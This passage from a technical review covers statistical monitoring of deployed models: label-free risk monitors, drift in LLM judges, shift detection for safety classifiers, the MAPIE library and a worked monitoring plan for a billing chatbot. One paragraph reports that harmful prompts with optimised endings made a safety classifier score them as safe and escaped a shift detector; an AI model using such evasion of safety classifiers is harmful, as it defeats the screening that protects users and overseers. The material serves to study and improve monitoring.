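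For a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1, the monitor also needs a threshold $\tau$ above which a loss counts as high. By Markov's inequality, the expected loss is at least $\tau$ times the probability that the loss exceeds $\tau$. Using this inequality loosens the bound on the risk, so Schirmer and colleagues also offer a test of the frequency of high losses. This test reacts faster, but its result is harder to interpret because the calibration procedure, not the user, chooses $\tau$.

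A fixed uncertainty threshold would soon stop working with TENT, because TENT lowers the uncertainty of every prediction. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source cases and chooses a new threshold. It picks the value that maximises the F1 score,

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}},$$

where TP counts flagged errors, FP false flags and FN missed errors. The method needs no labels from the target, but the labelled source sample has to remain available, and running the model on it takes extra computation. In the team's tests, 100 source cases worked almost as well as 1,000, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

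### Experiments with adapting models

Schirmer and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 20% and, in most tests, an increase of five percentage points in the error rate. The bound computed without labels stayed close to the bound computed with true labels on the increasingly noisy ImageNet photographs described earlier. Using the uncertainties directly as losses detected the violation in only one of four settings. The bound of Amoukou and colleagues, with uncertainty in place of the error estimator, was extremely loose for the 0–1 loss, and its assumption did not hold.

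They then tested four adaptation methods on four streams. The monitor raised no alarm on clean ImageNet photographs. It raised an alarm on heavily corrupted ones within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected the harm on a set of American school portraits, where the classifier was trained on pictures taken before 1970 and tested on pictures from 1970 to 2013. On satellite images, the risk rose without passing the limit, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

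The researchers made a model collapse by running TENT with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy images. After a few updates, the model gave every image the same label. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even with a tolerance of 20 percentage points. Recalibration probably explains the alarm. A collapsed model is wrong on nearly all the source cases too, so the threshold with the best F1 score flags almost everything.

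The monitor failed in two other situations. On the heavily corrupted photographs, the assumption was violated throughout the stream for the original, unadapted model. The procedure chooses a new threshold only when the model changes, so the threshold stayed at its original value. Schirmer and colleagues leave calibration for fixed models to future work. The unchanged threshold may also explain why their monitor raised no alarm in the CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, where the deployed network did not adapt.

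The second failure occurred with methods that adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale the weights for each class, which makes the uncertainties of different images very similar. The flags then no longer separated errors from correct predictions, and the bound became too loose to trigger an alarm even under severe noise. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype, a point typical of that class in the network's internal representation, gave a much tighter bound.

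Either failure would be hard to notice in deployment, because checking the assumption requires labels from the target stream. When labels arrive only at every $k$-th step, Zhang and colleagues use the prediction-powered estimate at the labelled steps and the uncertainty-based bound at the others. This combination still raised alarms earlier than using the few true labels alone, but its guarantee depends on the assumption holding at every unlabelled step.

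### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes another label-free monitor, D3M. It tests whether other models that fit the source data equally well would disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs. If they would, the source data do not determine the right answer for those inputs, and the deployed model may be wrong.

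Training many alternative models would be slow, so D3M gives the network a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over class scores. Each draw from this distribution gives an alternative set of predictions. Before deployment, the method repeatedly samples a batch of source inputs, draws many sets of predictions for it, and records the largest share of inputs on which any one set disagrees with the deployed model. After deployment, it computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if that number is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded values.

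D3M needs neither target labels nor the training data after deployment. In tests on batches of 50 cases, with a permitted false-positive rate of 10%, it detected 69% of the shifts known to reduce performance in heart-disease data, 74% in a new version of CIFAR-10, and 99% in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The heart-disease result had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs. On hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over several years in which a model that predicted death within 14 days kept its performance. It raised alarms when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients.

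The method's error limit applies to each batch separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every batch. The theory covers an idealised version for two classes and assumes that the correct label for each input does not change. It also identifies harmful shifts that the method cannot reliably detect. If the monitored model is poorly trained and the alternative models disagree with it at least as much on the source data as on the new data, the probability of an alarm stays close to the false-positive rate.

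Disagreement can also arise when the deployed model is right. Amoukou and colleagues tested an older disagreement method, Detectron, on health-survey data with no shift in the first 1,300 cases. Given the first 1,000 cases, it raised a false alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs. D3M may do better, but the reason they give applies to any disagreement monitor. If inputs move to a region where the deployed model is correct, an alternative model that fits the source data equally well can still be wrong there.

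### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods with the monitor that uses only true labels.

| Monitor | Labels needed in use | Assumption | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only, Podkopaev and Ramdas | All cases or a random sample | Labelled cases represent the stream | False-alarm probability at most $\delta$ for all time | Slow when labels are scarce |
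| Prediction-powered, Zhang and colleagues | At least one per step | Labelled cases represent the stream | Same | Little gain if the labelling model misses the deployed model's errors |
| Error estimator, Amoukou and colleagues | None | On average, false flags are no more common than on the source | Same, if the assumption holds and the bound allows drift | Misses many harmful shifts |
| Uncertainty, Schirmer and colleagues | None, but source labels must remain available | False flags increase by no more than the share of missed errors | Same, if the assumption holds | Fixed models under severe noise; uninformative uncertainty |
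| D3M, Nguyen and colleagues | None | The correct label for each input does not change | Approximate limit on false positives for each batch | False alarms add up over batches; unreliable on small batches |

A user with a few labels can also combine the approaches. The prediction-powered estimate is provably unbiased for any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on the input, as long as the user fixes the scoring rule beforehand. The score can therefore be an error estimator's prediction or the model's uncertainty. A misleading score delays the alarm but does not invalidate the guarantee. A weakly informative score can also delay it. In the two-class example, the correlation between flags and errors after the shift is only about 0.24, so a monitor with one label per step would raise the alarm sooner without the flags.

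## Monitoring language models and learned judges

Labels are even harder to get for language models, because someone may need several minutes to decide whether a long answer was right. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no single score suits every language model, but a sequence of numbers can often summarise a model's work well enough for a sequential test. To apply a risk monitor, the user must choose a unit of observation, a bounded loss, a source benchmark and a source of labels.

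### Units, losses and benchmarks

The unit can be one answer, one conversation or one complete task. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 61% in the first five turns of a dialogue to 8% in turns 81 to 100. If the unit is one answer, the measured risk therefore rises when users start having longer conversations, even if the model stays the same. If the unit is a conversation, its turns together produce one loss, so dependence between them does not invalidate the confidence bound.

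Some sequential tests run within a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one called E-valuator, in which a second model scores each step. The test divides the probability of the scores so far among failed runs by their probability among successful runs, and flags the run when this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test could wrongly flag up to 250 of a service's 5,000 successful daily runs. It is meant to stop a bad run early, whereas a risk monitor detects that bad runs have become more common.

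The simplest loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a success. A loss for wrong refusals, if averaged over all requests, also depends on how many requests are harmless. If a model refuses 10% of harmless requests and their share falls from 90% to 60%, the average loss falls from 9% to 6%, although the model treats harmless requests as before. The user can avoid this by computing the loss on harmless requests only. The user also needs a second loss for harmful answers, but can't rely on it alone, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on it.

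Convenient substitutes for the loss can mislead. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, a measure of its answers' stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a measure of coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

The source sample should come from the service's own traffic, for example from a pilot. It describes the model version running when it was collected. A provider may later change a hosted model through fine-tuning, a new system prompt or quantization (storing the weights less precisely), as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out. A risk monitor can detect the harm from such a change even if its operator doesn't know about the change.

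### Risk as a judge model measures it

Many companies use another language model, called a judge, to grade answers. Suppose the judge rejects a share $w$ of good answers and accepts a share $m$ of bad ones. If the true risk is $R$, the monitor measures

$$R_J = (1-m)\,R + w\,(1-R).$$

With $R = 0.10$, $m = 0.2$ and $w = 0.05$, the measured risk is 0.125. If $m$ and $w$ stay constant, a rise of 0.05 in the true risk raises the measured risk by only 0.0375, so the user should choose a smaller tolerance.

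But the judge can change too. If an update raises $w$ to 0.12, the measured risk rises to 0.188 even though the service is as good as before. With enough labels, this increase triggers an alarm at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An update that makes the judge more lenient can hide a real failure. If $m$ rises to 0.6 while the true risk rises to 0.18, the measured risk falls to 0.113.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

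*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-rated items, called anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge rates a randomly chosen anchor again. The items and the human ratings never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings must come from the judge.

Li's monitor runs two kinds of betting test. The main tests check for a drop in the product's quality, one for each combination of topic and rating scale. A cheap judge rates every item, a stronger judge rates a random 30%, and the monitor applies a correction similar to Zhang and colleagues'.

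The anchor tests look for a change in the strong judge. Write $g_i$ for the gap between judge and human on the $i$-th re-rated anchor, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ for the original judge's average gap. A gambler who bets that the judge has become stricter multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i),$$

and another gambler bets on the opposite. With five rating scales there are ten games, so a total false-alarm probability of 10% requires an alarm level of 100 in each.

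If the anchor tests raise an alarm before the main tests, or within a guard period of $W$ items after them, the system reports that the judge changed. If only the main tests raise an alarm, it reports that the product changed.

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so the probability of wrongly blaming the judge for it is at most 10%. There is no such limit on the probability of wrongly blaming the product for a change in the judge, because a stricter judge also lowers the ratings in the main tests, and these may reach their alarm level first. The proofs do not provide a guarantee against this error, although Li's conclusion mentions one.

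Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant answers, and replicated it on rated summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after item 300. Each condition had 60 runs. In one condition, a newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge. In another, the judge received a stricter prompt.

The next table compares three ways to test the anchor ratings from HelpSteer2. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, repeats an ordinary 5% test on recent ratings after every observation. Page–Hinkley is a classical detector that adds up deviations from the normal level, and Li set its threshold using 60 streams in which nothing changed. The delays are medians, counted in items.

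| Test | False alarms without a change | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% | 97%, after 498 | 97%, after 370 |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73%, after 130 | 73%, after 138 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, after 555 | 65%, after 530 |

The z-test raised an alarm before the judge changed in 16 of 60 runs, so its apparent speed is misleading. On the summaries, its false-alarm rate was 67%, against 3% for each of the other two. Page–Hinkley did better on the summaries. It detected the strict judge in every run, as the betting test did, but it needed 248 items where the betting test needed 205.

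Identifying the component at fault was harder than detecting a change. In 120 HelpSteer2 runs with the strict judge, half of which also had a real drop in quality, the verdict was wrong in 29 runs with a guard period of 50 items and in 10 with a period of 300. A longer guard period therefore reduces errors but delays the verdict that the product is at fault. Li also tested a weaker version with 50 anchors and one re-rating per 20 items, instead of 200 anchors and one re-rating per five items. With an artificially harsh judge, this version wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

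Humans need to rate the 200 anchors only once on all five scales, for a total of 1,000 ratings. Re-rating one anchor after every five items adds 20% of the full cost of having the strong judge rate every item. The complete system costs about 64% of that full cost.

The method can identify a change in only one component, even when both the product and the judge have changed, so the team has to check the product again after a verdict against the judge. The anchors also cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of answer. If a new product version writes longer answers and the judge has always underrated long answers, the judge's ratings of the product fall while its ratings of the anchors stay the same. Random human checks of current answers would reveal this.

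A third weakness is that Li treats the baseline $g_0$ as exact, because the experiments reuse stored ratings. A live judge may rate the same item differently each time, so a baseline from a single pass has some error that a gambler could slowly profit from. A team could rate each anchor several times at the start and add a margin for the remaining error.

### Shift detection for safety classifiers

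Safety classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content, also usually run without immediate labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a change in the classifiers' scores could serve as a warning. Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, most of them harmful.

The main detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of recent scores and that of a reference sample. Leong set the alarm threshold from the statistic's highest values in 50 streams without a shift. In 86.8% of the tests, the detector raised an alarm after the shift and no alarm on a paired stream without a shift. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other tests failed because the detector was too sensitive.

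As Leong acknowledges, this measures whether the detector catches a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A good classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so an alarm may just mean that the classifier is working. The detector also missed an important kind of failure. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts with endings optimised to make one classifier score them as safe, and it failed to react in 38 of 40 runs on that classifier. The classifier gave most of these prompts scores similar to those of harmless prompts.

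Leong has withdrawn two claims from earlier versions. One was that a Hoeffding interval computed on a sliding window is a confidence sequence, when in fact it had no guarantee over time.

A betting test detected weak shifts better than the KS detector in a comparison that gave the betting test 500 reference scores and the KS detector only 100. When 30% of the new prompts were of the shifted kind, the betting test detected the shift in all ten streams and the KS detector in four. With 500 reference scores each, both detected it in all ten, and the KS detector was faster, taking 72 steps compared with 123. On 120 streams with abrupt shifts, the KS detector needed 27.5 steps on average and the betting test 35.7.

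The KS detector therefore seems the better choice for a test of limited length on familiar traffic. But its false-alarm rate depends on how it was calibrated. For one classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixture. A longer run would also need a new threshold.

The betting test's guarantee holds for a run of any length, but only if the reference mean is known exactly. In Leong's simulations, estimating the mean from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate over 500 steps from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. An upper confidence bound such as $U_S$ would account for the error in the estimate.

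Leong also found a programming error that shows why each bet may use only past data. One version of the code used the current score to set the bet. On fair coin tosses, this version raised false alarms in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% after the correction.

### Risk monitoring in MAPIE

A team can avoid some of these errors by using the MAPIE library's `RiskMonitoring` class, which follows Podkopaev and Ramdas. According to MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, the class's main inputs are a loss, a false-alarm probability $\delta$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the labels and predictions for a reference sample. By default, $\delta$ is 0.05, split equally, and $\varepsilon$ is an absolute increase of 0.05. The class accepts only binary labels and predictions, so a language-model team would first have to record each task as a success or a failure.

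MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* demonstrates the class on a simulated two-class problem. The reference sample gives $U_S = 0.080$, so the alarm threshold is 0.130. The program processes three streams of 800 cases in batches of 25. It raises no alarm on the stable stream and detects both an abrupt shift halfway through and a slow drift.

MAPIE's defaults are cautious. It computes $U_S$ with Hoeffding's formula, which would raise the threshold in the two-class example from 0.202 to 0.220. For $L_t$ it uses the conjugate-mixture bound, tuned to be tightest after only a handful of labels, which widens the margin after 1,000 labels in that example from 0.047 to about 0.06. A user can lower the threshold by calculating a tighter $U_S$ separately and passing the resulting threshold to the class.

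The alarm flag also compares only the latest $L_t$ with the threshold. If the risk rises and then falls, the flag can switch back off, so a program that checks it once a month could miss an alarm. The class stores all earlier bounds, and the program should check those too.

According to MAPIE's documentation, the monitor needs labels. The labels can arrive late and cover only some cases, for example a sample labelled each month (MAPIE, *Exchangeability Tests*).

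### A set-up for one service

Suppose a phone company uses a language model to answer billing questions in 5,000 conversations a day. The unit is a conversation, and the loss is 1 if the assistant gave wrong information or refused a request it should have handled. Trained reviewers supply the labels, and each can check about 100 conversations a day.

The support team can handle 150 additional failures a day, or 3% of all conversations, so the company sets $\varepsilon = 0.03$. It accepts a 5% chance of ever investigating a false alarm, so $\delta = 0.05$. An unlucky $U_S$ would stay in use for years, which is a reason to make $\delta_S$ smaller than $\delta_T$. With $\delta_S = 0.01$ and $\delta_T = 0.04$, detection takes about as long as with an equal split, because the slightly higher threshold and the lower alarm level nearly cancel out.

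For the hold-out sample, reviewers label 2,000 random conversations from a pilot and find 160 failures, or 8%. The exact binomial method gives $U_S = 0.095$, so the alarm threshold is 0.125. If the true source risk is 0.08, a shift is harmful but undetectable when the risk settles between 0.11 and 0.125. Halving that gap would take about 8,000 labels, or 80 days of a reviewer's time. The company accepts the gap, which amounts to at most 75 failures a day beyond the tolerance.

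One reviewer then labels 100 random conversations a day. The company expects to use the model for years, so it tests the current risk with many gamblers who start at different times and share one unit of capital. The table shows the delays if the assistant gets worse after 300 good days. The figures for the restarting test assume the best possible bets and a starting capital of $1/t_0$, so real delays would be somewhat longer.

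| New failure rate | Delay with the restarting test | Time until the running risk reaches 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 26 days | 386 days |
| 20% | 6 days | 180 days |
| 30% | 1 to 2 days | 77 days |

At a failure rate of 16%, the assistant fails in 400 more conversations a day than before, or about 10,000 over the 26-day delay. A second reviewer would cut the delay to about 14 days and prevent almost 5,000 of those failures. The company has to weigh that against the reviewer's salary for a year.

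A judge model could rate all 5,000 conversations to give an early warning. At Li's price for a strong judge, this would cost about $8 a day if the conversations averaged 600 tokens, and more if they were longer. After a warning, the company can label more conversations without weakening the guarantee from human labels, as long as it still selects them at random.

The company should decide before launch how it will respond to an alarm. Reviewers could first re-label some old conversations, without seeing the original labels, to check whether their own standards have changed. Engineers would meanwhile check for changes to the model, the prompt or the documents the model retrieves. A fresh random sample of 400 conversations would estimate the size of the problem to within about four percentage points. The data that triggered the alarm are less suitable because they tend to exaggerate the increase.

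If the company confirms that the failure rate is high, it can return to an earlier version or send the affected questions to human staff. MAPIE recommends finding the source of the shift, retraining or recalibrating if appropriate, and testing again on representative data. The restarted monitor should keep the original $U_S$ so that small increases cannot add up across restarts. Each restart adds up to $\delta_T$ to the overall probability of a false alarm.

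### Monitoring many groups at once

An average failure rate can hide an increase in one group. Suppose the company serves 40 equally large groups, defined by language and type of question. If the failure rate doubles to 16% in one of them, the overall rate rises only from 8% to 8.2%. Li likewise found that separate tests for each topic detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, while a test on all topics together never detected it.

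With 40 separate tests, each gets a fortieth of $\delta_T$ and must reach a wealth of 1,000 instead of 25. This requires only modestly more labels, as with any reduction in $\delta$. The bigger problem is that each group gets only 2.5 labels a day. After 300 good days, a rise to 16% in one group would take almost three years to detect, while a rise to 50% would take about two weeks.

The hold-out sample is also too small to divide into groups. With 50 cases per group, four failures would give an upper bound of about 0.215 even before any correction. The company could use the common threshold of 0.125 for every group, but a group that the assistant has always served badly might then trigger an alarm.

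*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that controlling a change detector's average run length in each stream limits the number of false alarms in a given period, but not the share of alarms that are false. If each group's detector has an average run length of 10,000 labels, the company can expect up to one false alarm every 100 days. If one real failure also occurs each year, more than three quarters of its alarms could be false.

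Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no method with a finite run length can usefully limit the expected share of false alarms at every stopping time. If nothing has changed in any group, every alarm is false, so a user who stops at the first alarm has a share of 100%, however long that alarm took to arrive. They therefore limit the error divided by the expected monitoring time. To keep the expected share of false alarms at or below 10% when monitoring lasts 1,000 steps on average, the user would limit this ratio to 0.0001.

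The ordinary limit can be met with wealth processes that start from one unit of capital. The e-Benjamini–Hochberg method reports the largest number $k$ of groups whose wealth is at least $K/(k\alpha)$ each, where $K$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is the permitted expected share of false reports. With 40 groups and $\alpha = 0.04$, a group needs a wealth of 1,000 to be reported alone, but four groups can be reported together if each has at least 250. The method therefore suits problems that affect several groups at once, such as an update that is faulty in several languages. Each wealth process must remain valid when the user can see the data from all groups.

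### Evidence from production

Little published evidence comes from live services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence was vendors' claims.

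New applications of betting tests also rely mainly on benchmarks. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) uses the same kind of wealth process to detect when software loses track of an object in a video. They tested it on 50 recorded videos from each of four collections.

Stability Monitor, a sequential monitor described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), runs on live language models. It sends hosted models 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers to vectors, compares them with a baseline set, and accumulates evidence of a change over time. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature, the setting that controls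 randomness, from 0.7 to 0.6.

In November 2025, Stability Monitor found no change in the Kimi K2 model served by its developer, Moonshot, but reported a change at nearly every check of the same model served by another provider, DeepInfra. In December it flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Stability Monitor uses no labels, so its alarms show that the answers changed but not whether they became worse.
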